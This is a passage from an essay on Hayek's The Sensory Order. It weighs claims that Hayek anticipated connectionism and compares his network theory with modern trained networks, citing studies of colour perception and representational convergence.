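A restaurant is a made order, in which the owner decides who cooks and who serves. The restaurant trade of a large city is a grown order. Nobody decides how many Thai restaurants there will be or where, but a visitor can still expect to find one. Each restaurant is a made order within this grown one, and Hayek thought that any large society would similarly contain organisations such as families, firms and governments within a wider order that nobody organises.

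The absence of an organiser does not guarantee order. In the 1967 essay, which Lewis quotes, Hayek used the second law of thermodynamics, the law that disorder tends to increase in an isolated system, as the classic case in which the regular behaviour of the elements produces "perfect disorder". People could also follow rules that made society impossible, such as attacking or fleeing from everyone they met.

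Hayek then conceded that an order can be spontaneous even if people deliberately made some, or perhaps all, of the rules that produce it. A parliament may write the whole law of contract, for instance, without deciding who will sign a contract with whom or on what terms. The origin of the rules is therefore a separate question from the origin of the order, so calling an order spontaneous does not tell us whether anyone designed its rules. The same distinction applies to a trained network, whose developers write the learning rule but not the weights.

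It is not entirely clear whether a mind passes the four tests. Hayek described an organism as a special kind of spontaneous order, which suggests that a brain is part of one. In his theory, nobody places the connections, each forms according to the same general principle, and no nerve cell has information about the whole. But a brain seems to have a purpose, at least in that it helps keep the animal alive. Hayek also noted that the parts of a grown organism mostly keep fixed places, whereas people in a society can move around, leave or join. A mind also makes a *taxis*, as when the owner plans the restaurant, though on Hayek's view nobody planned the mind itself.

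### Iron filings and gardens

In the 1964 essay on kinds of order, which Hancock quotes, Hayek wrote that anyone who understands the forces behind a spontaneous order can create the conditions in which it will form. If we scatter iron filings on paper above a magnet, we can predict the general shape of the pattern they will form, but not where each filing will end up.

In his 1974 Nobel lecture, Hayek said that we should cultivate society as a gardener cultivates plants, by providing the right environment, rather than try to shape it as a craftsman shapes an object. A gardener decides what to plant and how much to water it, but not the position of every leaf.

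Hayek's image of the gardener distinguishes two ways of getting a result, but it doesn't show how much control the second way allows. Gardeners also prune, graft and pull things up, and over many generations plant breeders turned one wild species into cabbage, cauliflower and Brussels sprouts without arranging the plants' cells directly. People can therefore greatly influence an outcome without controlling its details. How far they can do so depends on how much they know about what they are tending, and Hayek urged caution because he thought nobody knows enough about a society to predict what a particular intervention will do.

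### Neurons, buyers and a stock of capital

By the late 1960s, Hayek was applying his ideas about social evolution to the mind. He suggested that the nervous system produces many patterns of action experimentally and keeps some of them. Lewis compares this to the competition between groups that, in Hayek's theory, determines which social rules survive. Such selection would give the brain a way to discard unsuccessful patterns, which the 1952 theory lacked. But Hayek wrote of patterns that help to preserve the species, so he may have meant evolution at least as much as learning within a single life.

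In 1977 Hayek looked back on *The Sensory Order* at a conference organised by Walter Weimer, a cognitive psychologist who admired the book. His talk, published in 1982 as "The Sensory Order after 25 Years", compared the flow of nerve impulses to a stock of capital, which inputs keep replenishing and which yields a stream of outputs. A factory's output today depends on this morning's deliveries and on the machines and half-finished goods already there. Similarly, a brain's response to a hiss depends on the sound and on the impulses already running through it.

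The comparison with a stock of capital shows how heavily each response depends on the past, but it has little to do with spontaneous order, because a stock of capital can belong to a single owner who decides where every machine goes.

Hayek addressed the parallel between the brain and the economy more directly in the discussion after the talk, which Oliva quotes. When an audience member asked him about it, he replied that both have to use widely dispersed knowledge. Each member, he said, whether "neuron, or buyer, or seller", does what benefits the whole system and can serve needs it knows nothing about.

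This is a clear statement that mind and market work in a similar way, although most of the rest of his answer, as Oliva quotes it, is about markets. In both, each part responds to local signals and none directs the whole. But buyers, unlike neurons, have purposes of their own and can refuse to trade. Prices also let people compare the scarcity of very different goods on a single scale, and nothing in *The Sensory Order* clearly does the same for nerve impulses.

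## Later readings of Hayek as a forerunner, and the objections to them

### From neglect to notice

When Hayek looked back on *The Sensory Order* at Weimer's conference in 1977, the book had been out for twenty-five years and had attracted little attention. Vanberg explains in his introduction to the 2017 edition that this was because psychologists did not suspect that an economist had anything important to tell them, and social scientists did not expect theoretical psychology to bear on their own work.

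A few readers did respond to the book. The psychologist Edwin Boring reviewed it in 1953. The publisher's page still quotes the *Quarterly Review of Biology*, which praised it as an encouraging attempt to bring biology, psychology and philosophy together. The physicist Erwin Schrödinger told Hayek that he agreed in general, with some reservations, and the zoologist John Z. Young sent a long, encouraging letter that pointed out the similarity to Hebb's work. But Hayek cared most about the opinions of Popper and the animal behaviour researcher Konrad Lorenz, and their reserve disappointed him more than anything else.

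Agonito (1975), in *Hayek Revisited*, complained that philosophers too had largely ignored *The Sensory Order*, an extremely perceptive book, despite what it offered on memory, learning and consciousness. In 1976 Weimer wrote to Hayek that psychologists were slow to recognise anything significant, but that a few now considered the book a necessary preliminary to any future cognitive psychology.

### What Edelman and Fuster credit Hayek with

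Two neuroscientists did most to change the book's reputation. One was Gerald Edelman, who had won a Nobel Prize in 1972 and later worked on the brain. He acknowledged Hayek in a 1982 article and, as *The Other Side of Hayek* (2008) points out, again in his 1987 book *Neural Darwinism*. He was most impressed by Hayek's understanding that the key to perception is the nature of classification. He was praising how Hayek posed the problem rather than his account of how nerves solve it. Edelman had a different mechanism, in which the brain starts with many varied groups of neurons and experience favours some over others.

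Joaquin Fuster gave Hayek more credit. In 1976 he wrote to Hayek that, after almost twenty years of research on the nervous system, he no longer thought neurons that detect particular outside features could explain what happens in the cortex, the brain's outer layer. He said Hayek's idea of classification was the best he had found for interpreting experiments on a part of the cortex involved in vision. He had also based a new series of experiments partly on Hayek's approach, so the book had some influence in at least one laboratory.

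Fuster's best-known claim is in *Memory in the Cerebral Cortex* (1995), where he called Hayek the first to propose memory networks in the cortex "on a major scale". He wrote that Hayek's model contains most of the elements of later mathematical models of associative memory, in which part of a pattern retrieves the rest. He also thought the model was in some respects easier to check against the brain than models developed 50 to 60 years later. *The Sensory Order* had come out only 43 years earlier, so he must have been counting from Hayek's student paper of 1920.

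Fuster (2018), in *From the Percept to the Mind*, calls Hayek a precursor of modern connectionism because Hayek explained perceptions by relations between simpler elements. Fuster updates the theory with networks he calls "cognits". A cognit is a set of neurons whose connections experience has strengthened and which together represent a memory or an item of knowledge. One neuron can belong to many cognits. In the back part of the cortex, cognits form a hierarchy, from areas that deal with a single sense up to areas that combine several, including one that combines the sounds of words with their written forms. Fuster identifies cognits with Hayek's classes, and the hierarchy with Hayek's classes of classes.

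This evidence fits Hayek's theory, but it fits Hebb's about equally well. Fuster writes of "Hebbian–Hayekian" principles, and he credits the anatomist Santiago Ramón y Cajal with first proposing that experience modifies the connections between neurons. He describes no experiment testing the claim that most clearly separates Hayek from Hebb, that an impulse's connections fully account for its quality. *Hayek, Hebb, and Heisenberg* (2013) ranks *The Sensory Order* among the most creative books on the "general philosophy of neuroscience", which seems to me to describe its strength fairly.

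Fuster also disputes the book's last sentence, in which Hayek writes that we shall never be able to say which physical events correspond to a particular mental event. According to Fuster, brain imaging shows that thinking through a plan of movements activates the same frontal networks as carrying it out. But imaging identifies a network, and Hayek was writing about particular events, so he and Fuster may disagree less than Fuster suggests.

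### Smith's case for Hayek as a connectionist

Smith, who describes himself as something of a sceptic about artificial intelligence, compared Hayek's theory with the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky's 1987 account of connectionism. Smolensky held that thinking happens below the level of symbols, in units too small to match anything we recognise in conscious thought.

Hayek's network also works at this level. Older theories of association linked ideas, such as those of smoke and fire, whereas Hayek linked nerve impulses, which mean nothing until they have connections. A unit in an artificial network likewise has no value of its own, only a position in the whole. Neither system has a store of memories, and inhibition in Hayek's network plays the same role as a negative weight in an artificial one.

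Smith found a less obvious likeness to connectionism in Hayek's remark that the same event can both be classified and classify other events. If the impulse *a* has the following {*p*, *q*, *r*}, then *p* helps to classify *a* by occurring after it. But *p* also has a following of its own, which classifies *p*. So the network does not store rules separately from the things it applies them to. Connectionists likewise refuse to separate knowing a rule from using it.

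Smith mentions that a 1988 article on neural networks by Jack Cowan and David Sharp had already suggested a link between Hayek's work and Boltzmann machines, which are networks whose units switch on and off partly by chance.

These likenesses are enough to place Hayek among the connectionists in a broad sense, but they do not distinguish him from Hebb. Smith calls the position he criticises "Hayekian-Hebbian connectionism".

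### Nerves, reasoning and planning

Smith raised five objections to this position. Some apply to any theory that explains the mind in terms of nerves, and others depend on what networks could do in 1997.

Smith first objected to Hayek's language. People perceive, remember and learn, and Smith doubted that we know what we mean when we say that a nervous system does. We say that a woman signs a contract, not that her hand does. Hayek has a good answer for "classify", because he defined it as responding in the same way to different events, which even a ball-sorting machine can do. A careful writer could also replace "the network remembers" with "earlier impulses changed the connections, so later impulses travel differently". Hayek's claim that the order of the impulses is the same thing as the order of the qualities a person experiences is harder to defend, because no definition can establish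 it. It depends on his argument that a quality consists only of its relations, which Smith's point about language doesn't refute.

Smith also thought Hayek had no way of dealing with deliberate reasoning, which he called a standard failing of connectionist approaches. *Language and Thought* (2025) notes that, before today's language models, many scientists and philosophers argued that neural networks would need an added symbolic system to reason as well as people. Language models now work through long problems in mathematics and programming without one. *Language and Thought* attributes their success to natural language, which it says makes general inference computationally manageable.

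*Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026) acknowledges that connectionist models underlie language models, which some cognitive scientists consider the best theories of language we have, but does not accept that this settles the matter. Fodor and Pylyshyn had asked why anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. A network that handles both sentences shows that a network can do this, but does not explain why the two abilities go together in people.

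The success of language models only partly defends Hayek, because it shows that networks can reason but not that he knew how they do it. His section on conceptual thought is just seven numbered paragraphs long. If *Language and Thought* is right about the importance of language, his theory also lacks the most important element, language, which Popper had pressed him on in 1952.

As part of the same objection, Smith argued that Hayek could not distinguish a pattern that matches something from a thought *about* it. The rings in a tree trunk match the weather of past years, but the tree has no thoughts about rain. Hayek's best reply is that the model in an animal's brain, unlike tree rings, predicts events, helps the animal choose what to do, and changes when it conflicts with what the animal senses. I think that is enough to separate a representation from a mere trace, though it doesn't explain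 why some representations are conscious.

Smith raised a related objection, that Hayek's system has no place for a self that plans, chooses and deliberately shapes its own character. He thought this especially awkward for Hayek, whose social science depends on methodological individualism, the principle that explanations of society should start from the actions of individuals.

Hayek had an account of purposive behaviour, but Fuster agrees that it is incomplete. Hayek tried to cover action by including the signals that muscles send back to the brain, but this leaves out concepts and plans of action. To account for these, Fuster adds a second hierarchy in the frontal lobes, with the prefrontal cortex at the top. The prefrontal cortex plans, directs attention, holds information for immediate use and helps to make decisions. Patients with extensive prefrontal damage cannot form plans and carry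 them out.

Networks of neurons therefore plan, and Hayek could have added planning to his theory without giving up any of its principles. The theory still has no separate self directing the network, but methodological individualism requires only people who have reasons and act on them. Hayek thought we would always have to describe people in those terms.

### Shared senses and new classes

Smith objected that people's senses are remarkably alike and stay much the same through life, and that newborn babies already have impressive abilities. If experience built the order of the senses, we might expect people with different experiences to have very different senses. Smith thought Klüver's introduction made the problem worse by praising the theory for implying that experimenters could change sensory qualities or even create new ones, which seemed impossible to Smith.

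The best reply is that Hayek thought people inherit many of their connections, so he never believed in a blank slate. Fuster calls this inheritance "phyletic memory", the memory of the species, and locates it in the brain areas that first receive signals from the senses. Individual memories build on that base. People also have similar bodies and live among similar objects, which should give them similar connections even where they inherit none. As for stability, Hayek expected each new connection to matter less as the total grew.

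Qualities may also change. An apprentice wine taster may be unable to tell two wines apart at first, but find them quite different after a year. Smith could say that the tastes were always different and that the apprentice has learned to notice the difference. On Hayek's definition, the tastes themselves have changed, because they now have different effects.

But the more of the sensory order we inherit, the less Hayek's rule of learning explains, although his claim about what a quality consists of would survive. Natural selection preserves a connection because animals that had it left more offspring, which is not the same as recording that two stimuli occurred together.

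Smith's final objection was that real-life classification is open-ended, whereas the standard networks of his day could learn only if someone fixed the list of categories in advance. A network with three outputs, for cat, rabbit and elephant, has to classify a hedgehog as one of the three. Smith compared this with the economist G. L. S. Shackle's remark that economists treat a business decision like an examination question, where the candidate can assume the examiner has supplied enough information.

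This objection never applied well to Hayek, whose network has no list of outputs, and it no longer applies to the leading artificial networks. A language model has a fixed stock of words and word fragments but can combine them freely. A shopkeeper can invent the category "complaints that are really about the weather" and ask the model to pick them out. Engineers who have trained a network to transcribe standard English can also now adapt it to a Welsh accent by starting from its existing weights and continuing training with Welsh speakers. Smith had written that they would need to start from scratch.

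Smith quotes a remark by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus that raises a deeper question. A network should treat new inputs of the same type in the same way, but what counts as the same type? Hayek would answer that it depends on the connections of whatever is doing the sorting. If he is right, a network and a person could each sort inputs consistently but into different types.

### Was Hayek asking Kant's question?

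Rust doubts the comparison for another reason. In *Hayek, Connectionism, and Scientific Naturalism*, he argues that it misrepresents what Hayek was trying to do. Before making this argument, he pursues the comparison at length, applying to Hayek the arguments that Fodor, Pylyshyn and the philosopher John Searle made in the debate over connectionism.

*Hayek, Connectionism, and Scientific Naturalism* presents Searle as asking how there can be consciousness, language or free will in a universe that consists entirely of physical particles. Anyone who asks this takes the physical world as given and tries to find a place in it for the mind. Rust thinks Hayek's assumptions were closer to Kant's. For Kant, the mind has already given order to the world we experience, so we cannot assume we know that world independently of our minds.

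Some passages in *The Sensory Order* sound Kantian. Hayek writes that the qualities we attribute to an object are relations by which our nervous system classifies it, not properties of the object itself. In another passage, cited by Smith, he says that we could not perceive an event if the impulses it caused in the brain were of an entirely new kind, because a mind can experience only what it can already classify.

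Smith accepts that Hayek's theory has a small Kantian element but limits it to the senses. He finds nothing in Hayek to suggest that the worlds of physics and neurology are also just products of how scientists classify. *Hayek's Solution to the Mind-Body Problem* likewise treats Hayek as answering a standard question about how mental life can be part of nature.

Another reason against a purely Kantian reading is that Hayek accepted that certain discoveries about nerves would refute his theory. Such discoveries can refute a scientific theory of the brain, but it would be odd for them to refute a claim about what any possible experience must be like.

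Rust may still be right about which question mattered most to Hayek. But that would make little difference to whether Hayek was a forerunner, because a mechanism can anticipate a later one regardless of what its inventor wanted it to explain.

### The first systematic treatise on connectionism?

Pasquinelli makes the boldest claim for Hayek's priority. He calls *The Sensory Order* the first systematic treatise on connectionism and considers its theory of mind far more advanced than symbolic AI, which historians usually date to a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College. That comparison is hard to judge. Hayek had a richer account of perception, but he had no program, while symbolic AI researchers had by 1956 a working program that proved theorems in logic.

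The publication dates contradict the claim that Hayek was first. McCulloch and Pitts published their networks of model neurons in 1943, nine years before Hayek's book, though we might discount their work because it was a short paper that dealt mainly with fixed networks. Hebb's *The Organization of Behavior*, published in 1949, is a stronger counterexample because it is a systematic, book-length theory of networks that learn.

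Other scholars date the start of connectionism much earlier. Guest and Martin (2025), in *A Metatheory of Classical and Modern Connectionism*, cite the historian Margaret Boden, who traces it to the 1740s, when David Hartley proposed that thinking rests on mechanisms of association in the brain. Guest and Martin describe a start in the 1940s as the more conservative estimate, which is still before Hayek published *The Sensory Order*.

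Hayek's supporters could point to his student paper of 1920, which he said contained the whole principle of the theory. The paper is good evidence that he reached the idea independently of Hebb, and of McCulloch and Pitts, but it was unpublished and was not a treatise. The 1952 book also borrowed from later work. Lewis found in drafts of the book that Hayek drew on Kenneth Craik, one of the British founders of cybernetics, for his account of how a pattern of impulses can model the world and produce expectations.

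In *'The market is a computer'*, an excerpt from his 2023 book on the social history of AI, Pasquinelli (2024) distinguishes Hayek's "Gestalt-connectionism" from the logical connectionism of McCulloch and Pitts and the statistical connectionism of Rosenblatt. This distinction allows a much narrower claim, that Hayek may well have written the first treatise on connectionism of the Gestalt kind.

Pasquinelli also writes in the excerpt that McCulloch and Pitts influenced Hayek to reduce cognition to simple decisions, like those of a network whose last unit outputs yes or no. This doesn't fit the book very well. Hayek had his basic principle more than twenty years before their paper, and in his theory membership of a class is a matter of degree, because it depends on how far followings overlap.

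More modest descriptions of Hayek are easier to defend. Mariutti, in *Economics as cognitive science*, calls him "a kind of forerunner" of connectionism, and *Artificially intelligent agents in the social and behavioral sciences* calls the book "philosophically trailblazing". Even "forerunner of connectionism" needs care, because Guest and Martin argue that connectionism before about 2010 differs from later connectionism in its goals, mechanisms and scientific questions. Hayek could be close to the earlier connectionism but much further from the later kind.

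### A theory made for the market?

Pasquinelli also makes the political claim that Hayek's theory of mind served to support a particular, ideological view of the market. He reconstructs Hayek's thought from the economics to the psychology, but Hayek worked in the opposite order. Hayek wrote his student paper twenty-five years before *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, so he could hardly have devised the theory to defend an argument he had not yet made.

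Hayek could still have used the theory for this purpose after writing the 1920 paper, and Pasquinelli may mean only that. By the 1970s Hayek was comparing neurons with buyers and sellers. But his economic argument does not depend on his psychology, because the shipper knows about half-empty steamers and the planner doesn't, regardless of how nerves work.

It is also unclear whether Hayek's psychology supports his politics. Pasquinelli believes it justifies methodological individualism, because each person sees the world through a partial and private classification, while Smith believes it leaves methodological individualism without a basis, because it has no place for a self that chooses. Since two careful readers disagree about this, Hayek's economics probably did not depend much on his psychology.

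Pasquinelli's own history contains another reason for doubt. Two decades after Hayek's 1945 essay, the socialist economist Oskar Lange replied that a planner could put the equations of the economy into an electronic computer and have the solution in less than a second. Lange then described the market as a very old calculating device that approaches a solution by trial and error, using feedback to correct mistakes. Pasquinelli compares this to how a neural network learns, and places it in Hayek's connectionist tradition. If Pasquinelli is right, an advocate of planning and planning's best-known critic both used the same picture of the market.

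The historian Orit Halpern gives a related account but focuses more on the influence of the idea of the network after Hayek. *The Future will not be Calculated* (2022), her article on Hayek, Hebb and Rosenblatt, argues that all three believed networks could learn and evolve in ways that no single neuron or person could. On her reading, this belief implied that minds, machines and economies could all adapt without government.

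Halpern (2025), in *Models, Markets, and Artificial Intelligence*, traces the idea in finance. The New York Stock Exchange brought in computers from the 1960s, partly because clerks could not keep up with the volume of trading and partly because officials hoped that rule-following machines would need no regulation. In 1997 the company that ran the exchange's technical operations approached architects about a virtual trading floor. The architects' images show numbers moving and trades going through, but no people. Halpern thinks neural networks make institutions like the exchange look like products of evolution, so attempts to plan or reform them seem unnatural.

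Halpern's account of the sources is less reliable. She writes that Hayek inherited his idea "directly" from Hebb, but according to Hayek's preface he already had the principle in 1920. She also wrongly describes Rosenblatt's 1958 article in *Psychological Review* as a Dartmouth paper. Rosenblatt cited Hayek when discussing theories of the brain, and these citations do not show that he shared Hayek's view of markets. Both men may still have contributed, as Halpern believes, to a wider change in how people thought about decisions.

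Her strongest point is that people build computer systems and stock exchanges and can therefore change them, and that comparing them to neurons is no reason not to try. This point holds regardless of who influenced whom.

Popular writers now make much larger claims. Holistic News' *The Hayek Effect* credits Hayek with predicting the AI revolution and calls the idea of spontaneous order in *The Sensory Order* prophetic. The book contains no such forecast. The closest it comes is a passing remark that a mind might be built from electrical parts, and Hayek did not yet use the term "spontaneous order". The article also says that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky listed Hayek's work in bibliographies of the field around 1960. If so, Rosenblatt was not the only early AI researcher who knew of it, although a bibliography entry does not show that the work had any influence.

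In September 2026 City Journal's *What Hayek Can Teach Us About AI Safety* recommended Hayek's lessons on knowledge and spontaneous order as the best guide to making AI safe. Those lessons come mainly from his economics and social theory, so this kind of argument should be judged separately from the question of whether he anticipated neural networks.

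## Hayek's network compared with the trained networks of today

Guest and Martin warn that connectionism changed around 2010, so this section compares Hayek's network with the ones in use now. Both store what they learn in much the same way, but they learn it differently.

| Feature | Hayek's network | A trained network today |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting structure, which holds the knowledge | The map of connections | The weights |
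| Momentary activity | The model | The activations |
| What makes two inputs alike | Overlapping followings | Similar patterns of activation |
| What changes a connection | Impulses that occur together | Gradient descent towards a training objective |
| When learning stops | Never, though it slows down | Usually when the developers finish training |
| Where the input comes from | The organism's own senses and body | Data that developers select, much of it made by people |

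### Likeness in a list of numbers

An artificial network turns each input into a list of activations. In a made-up example, a layer of three units responds to a red patch with (0.9, 0.4, 0.1), to an orange patch with (0.8, 0.5, 0.1) and to a blue patch with (0.1, 0.3, 0.9). Researchers often measure the similarity of two such lists by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The cosine here is 0.99 for red and orange and 0.32 for red and blue.

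No single number in these lists stands for redness. If we rotated all the lists together, the similarities between them would not change. Likewise, Hayek's net of rubber threads remains the same net when someone crumples it. If two inputs produce identical activations throughout a layer, the later layers will treat them identically, which is very close to Hayek's definition of when two qualities are the same.

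In the introduction to Hayek's book, Klüver mentions the physiologist Johannes von Kries, who believed that the existence of similarities was an ultimate fact that neither needed nor allowed an explanation. Trained networks are a counterexample, at least for their own kind of similarity. A network's weights are random before training. Afterwards, its representation of red may be close to its representation of orange, and researchers can study which data and which objective made them close.

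Hayek's map and model also have close counterparts in a language model's weights and activations. The activations depend on both the weights and the text so far, so the word "hiss" produces different activations after a sentence about kettles than after one about snakes. But in Hayek's theory the impulses also slowly form new connections in the map, whereas using a language model normally leaves its weights unchanged.

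### Gradient descent and next-word prediction

Today's networks learn by gradient descent, the procedure that trained the picture-sorting network described earlier. For each weight, the computer works out whether a slight increase would raise or lower the error, and then moves the weight in the direction that lowers it:

new weight = old weight − η × slope

The slope is how steeply the error rises as the weight increases, and η, the learning rate, is a small number the developers choose.

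For example, if a unit has one incoming connection of weight 0.5 and the sender's activation is 2, the unit's output is 1. Suppose the correct output is 3 and the error is the square of the difference, which is 4. The slope of the error with respect to the weight is −8, so increasing the weight will reduce the error. With a learning rate of 0.05, the weight rises by 0.4 to 0.9, which brings the output to 1.8 and the error to 1.44. In a real network, the computer works out the slopes backwards from the output layer and adjusts all the weights at once.

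Under a rule like Hayek's, the change in a connection depends only on what happens at its two ends. Under gradient descent, it also depends on the error at the output, which may be many layers away, so two units that are constantly active together can still end up with a weak or negative connection if that reduces the error.

Language models learn mainly by predicting the next word, or fragment of a word. Given "The kettle began to", the network assigns a probability to every item in its vocabulary. If the text continues with "whistle" and the network gave that word a probability of 0.2, the error is −ln 0.2, or about 1.61. If an adjustment raises the probability to 0.25, the error falls to about 1.39. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the next word. Developers usually then train the model further, for example on good answers to questions.

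Prediction from context resembles learning by co-occurrence. "Crimson" and "scarlet" seldom appear side by side, but both appear near "lips", "robes" and "blood". Training tends to make a network respond to the two words in similar ways, because it can then use what it has learned about one to predict what comes after the other. In Hayek's theory, too, two stimuli become alike by occurring with the same other stimuli.

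But a predictor does more than record which words go together. "Hot" and "cold" also appear in many of the same sentences, and a network that treated them alike would be bad at predicting the next word after "She burned her hand because the pan was". In Hayek's network, "burned" would be just one association that the two words don't share, among many that they do, whereas gradient descent will amplify that difference as far as it helps the prediction.

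Hayek came close to this idea, because in his theory new signals correct errors in the model. If those errors also changed the map, his network would learn in roughly the modern way.

### Colours, tones and tastes learned from text

Hayek's central claim is that sensory qualities consist of their relations to one another. Experiments on networks can show whether relations are enough to tell one quality from another, and whether learning can produce those relations. They cannot prove the claim itself, since a network might reproduce all the relations and still lack something that people have.

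Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues asked GPT models to rate the similarity of pairs of stimuli in an early study, *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (2023). The models received only text, such as web colour codes. They rated 14 colours, 25 tones and 10 flavours, as well as consonants, levels of loudness and musical instruments. The researchers averaged ten ratings for each pair. GPT-4's ratings for pitch correlated with people's at 0.92, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Agreement was also high for colours and loudness. The best models did less well on consonants (0.57), taste (0.54) and timbre (0.42), the quality that distinguishes a cello from an oboe.

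The ratings also followed human patterns. The models rated two tones as especially similar if they were exactly an octave apart, as Western listeners do. When the researchers plotted colours so that those GPT-4 rated as similar lay close together, they got the familiar colour wheel, although wavelengths lie along a straight line.

These models resemble Mees's deaf investigator, who learned the theory of music without hearing a note. Unlike the investigator, who measured vibrations, the models learned from what hearing people had written. When asked to explain its ratings of tones, GPT-4 referred to octaves, ratios and harmonic relations, much as a music textbook would.

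The main difficulty in using such results to support Hayek is that a model trained on human text may copy a sensory order that people already have, while Hayek wanted to explain how stimulation builds one. Marjieh and colleagues present their results as a lower bound on how much perceptual information language contains. They also found that GPT-4's colour categories changed with the language of the prompt. When prompted in Russian, which has separate everyday words for light and dark blue, GPT-4 divided the blues into two categories, as Russian speakers do, although the colour codes were the same as in English.

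Simple memorising is a less likely explanation because the human data on pitch and consonants were new. The other four sets came from earlier publications that the models might have seen, and each prompt contained three human ratings as examples.

A high correlation can also hide differences in structure. In *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences*, Kawakita and colleagues (2023) ran a stricter test on 93 colours, using a method that ignores their names. Given two unlabelled tables of similarity ratings, one from people and one from a GPT model, the method searches for the pairing of rows that best preserves the similarities. The researchers then check whether it has paired red with red. The method could match the human and GPT structures from these similarities alone. It could not match people with typical colour vision to simple models that calculate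 similarity from a colour's numerical coordinates, even though the correlations were reasonably high. So the GPT models had probably done more than compare the numbers in the colour codes.

This result helps Hayek, because relations could not identify each colour if the structure were symmetrical. On an evenly spaced colour circle, for example, we could rotate every colour one place without changing any of the similarities between colours. If the human structure is as asymmetrical as the matching suggests, switching colours around would change some of those similarities. We can still imagine someone with an entirely different set of qualities in the same positions, and Hayek would still have to rely on his argument that such a difference is meaningless.

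The psychologist Amos Tversky raised an older objection to plotting similarities as distances at all. As *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) mentions, he argued that human judgements of similarity break the rules that distances obey. One such rule is that if A is near B and B is near C, then A cannot be very far from C. Hayek's theory has no such rule, so the objection applies more to the plots than to his theory.

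### Networks that learn from pictures

Networks trained on pictures without text are a better test of whether stimulation can build a sensory order. The early results were poor. *Divergences in Color Perception between Deep Neural Networks and Humans* (2023) compared image networks with 200 majority human judgements of which colours looked more alike. A simple algorithm without a neural network agreed with 71% of the judgements, more than any of the networks did.

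Networks do better at dividing colours into categories. *Emergent color categorization in a neural network trained for object recognition* had already reported that such categories can appear without any training on colour names. In *Exploring the categorical nature of colour perception*, Akbarinia (2025) used an odd-one-out task to measure how closely networks' categories match people's. The network receives four shapes, two in the test colour and two in standard colours such as red and orange. If it picks the red shape as the odd one out, that counts as a vote for calling the test colour orange. Networks trained to recognise objects put up to 76% of the colour samples in the same category as people. The figure rose to 89% for the image half of CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, and to 95% when Akbarinia also used its text half.

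Akbarinia then compared 24 networks with the same design, trained on the same pictures for different tasks. Human-like categories appeared mostly in networks that had learned to identify objects or scenes. They were absent from networks trained on simpler tasks, such as reproducing the picture or removing noise from it. This is awkward for Hayek because the task made the difference, and his theory of learning doesn't include tasks. He could reply that animals have needs, and that the impulses that register those needs become part of the followings.

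Igali and Shamoi (2026), in *Beyond Color Geometry*, seem to have found the opposite. They compared eleven image networks with a model of human colour naming based on a survey of 2,496 people, in which a colour can belong partly to red and partly to dark red. Masked autoencoders, which learn without labels or captions by filling in hidden parts of pictures, matched the model best. They scored 0.67, and no other network scored above 0.58. When the researchers discounted the part of the match that ordinary colour distance could explain, the gap widened to 0.47 against 0.28.

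The two findings are compatible because Akbarinia tested where the boundaries between colours fall, whereas the masked autoencoders were best at matching how gradually one colour shades into the next. Igali and Shamoi found little difference among the eleven networks on sharp categories. Akbarinia also observed that networks with the wrong boundaries could still have similar underlying continuous responses. Igali and Shamoi caution that their networks differed in training data and size as well as in objective, so the objective may not fully explain the result.

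Language seems to sharpen an order that networks already learn from images. Gokan and Shapiro (2026), in *Alignment and Refinement*, examined 21 networks, some trained only on images and others on images and language. They concluded that language amplified minor distinctions that image-only networks already made and did not create new categories. Words still have a strong influence in networks that handle both images and language. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) reports that colours with similar names cluster together, however far apart they are in colour space. These clusters predicted the models' confidence in a similarity task (correlations of 0.78 to 0.84) better than the colours' distances did (0.60 to 0.66).

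Studies of whole objects also find a closer match to people when training includes language. Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, collected similarity ratings for all 64,620 pairs of 360 photographs of rocks. All the types of network tested captured lightness and grain size well. For how red or green a rock was, the correlation with human ratings was 0.009 for an image-only network, 0.09 for a CLIP-type network, and 0.32 to 0.75 for language models that accept images. *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences* (2025) matched networks to people using only the relations among 1,854 objects. CLIP models matched people's judgements in detail, while image networks trained without labels mostly recovered broad categories.

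Even networks trained only on images reflect human influence. People took the photographs and chose the object labels on which recognition networks train. Cameras record each point of a scene as amounts of red, green and blue because people have three kinds of colour receptor. This may partly explain why Igali and Shamoi found some of the human colour structure in the early layers of all eleven networks. Hayek could accept this prior sorting, because he thought the lower centres of the brain sort signals before they reach the higher ones. But it means that these networks do not build their order from unsorted stimulation.

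### Do separate networks arrive at the same order?

On Hayek's theory, people with similar bodies and surroundings should develop similar maps. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed a stronger claim about artificial networks, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. It holds that as networks grow and train on more data, their internal representations converge, even between networks that learn from pictures and networks that learn from text.

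Huh and colleagues tested this on 1,024 pictures with captions. For each picture, they found the ten others that an image network treated as most similar. They did the same for its caption with a language model, then counted how many of the ten matched. Better language models had more matches with the image networks.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, suspected that larger networks score higher on such tests partly because size itself raises the score. They shuffled the captions to measure how much agreement arises by chance, then corrected the scores for it. On a common measure of overall similarity, the correlation between a language model's ability and its agreement with image networks fell from 0.86 to 0.45. On a measure of shared neighbours, it stayed near 0.85. The networks placed the same items close together, but at different distances.

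*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) extended this result beyond near neighbours. For each network, the researchers found the shortest set of links that joins all the items. More capable networks had more of these links in common, but the agreement weakened when the links also had to have the same lengths. Hayek's rubber net illustrates this well, because stretching its threads changes their lengths but not what they connect. But likeness in his theory comes in degrees, so networks that share only the links share only part of a sensory order in his sense.

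The agreement is also coarse. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated the neighbour test with up to 15 million items. The share of common neighbours fell from 13.5% to 0.8%, still hundreds of times what chance would produce. Among only 1,024 items, a picture of a car may have few other cars as possible neighbours. Among millions, the image network finds cars in the same pose, while the language model finds captions about the same make. Pairs of networks trained on the same kind of data kept their agreement as the collection grew.

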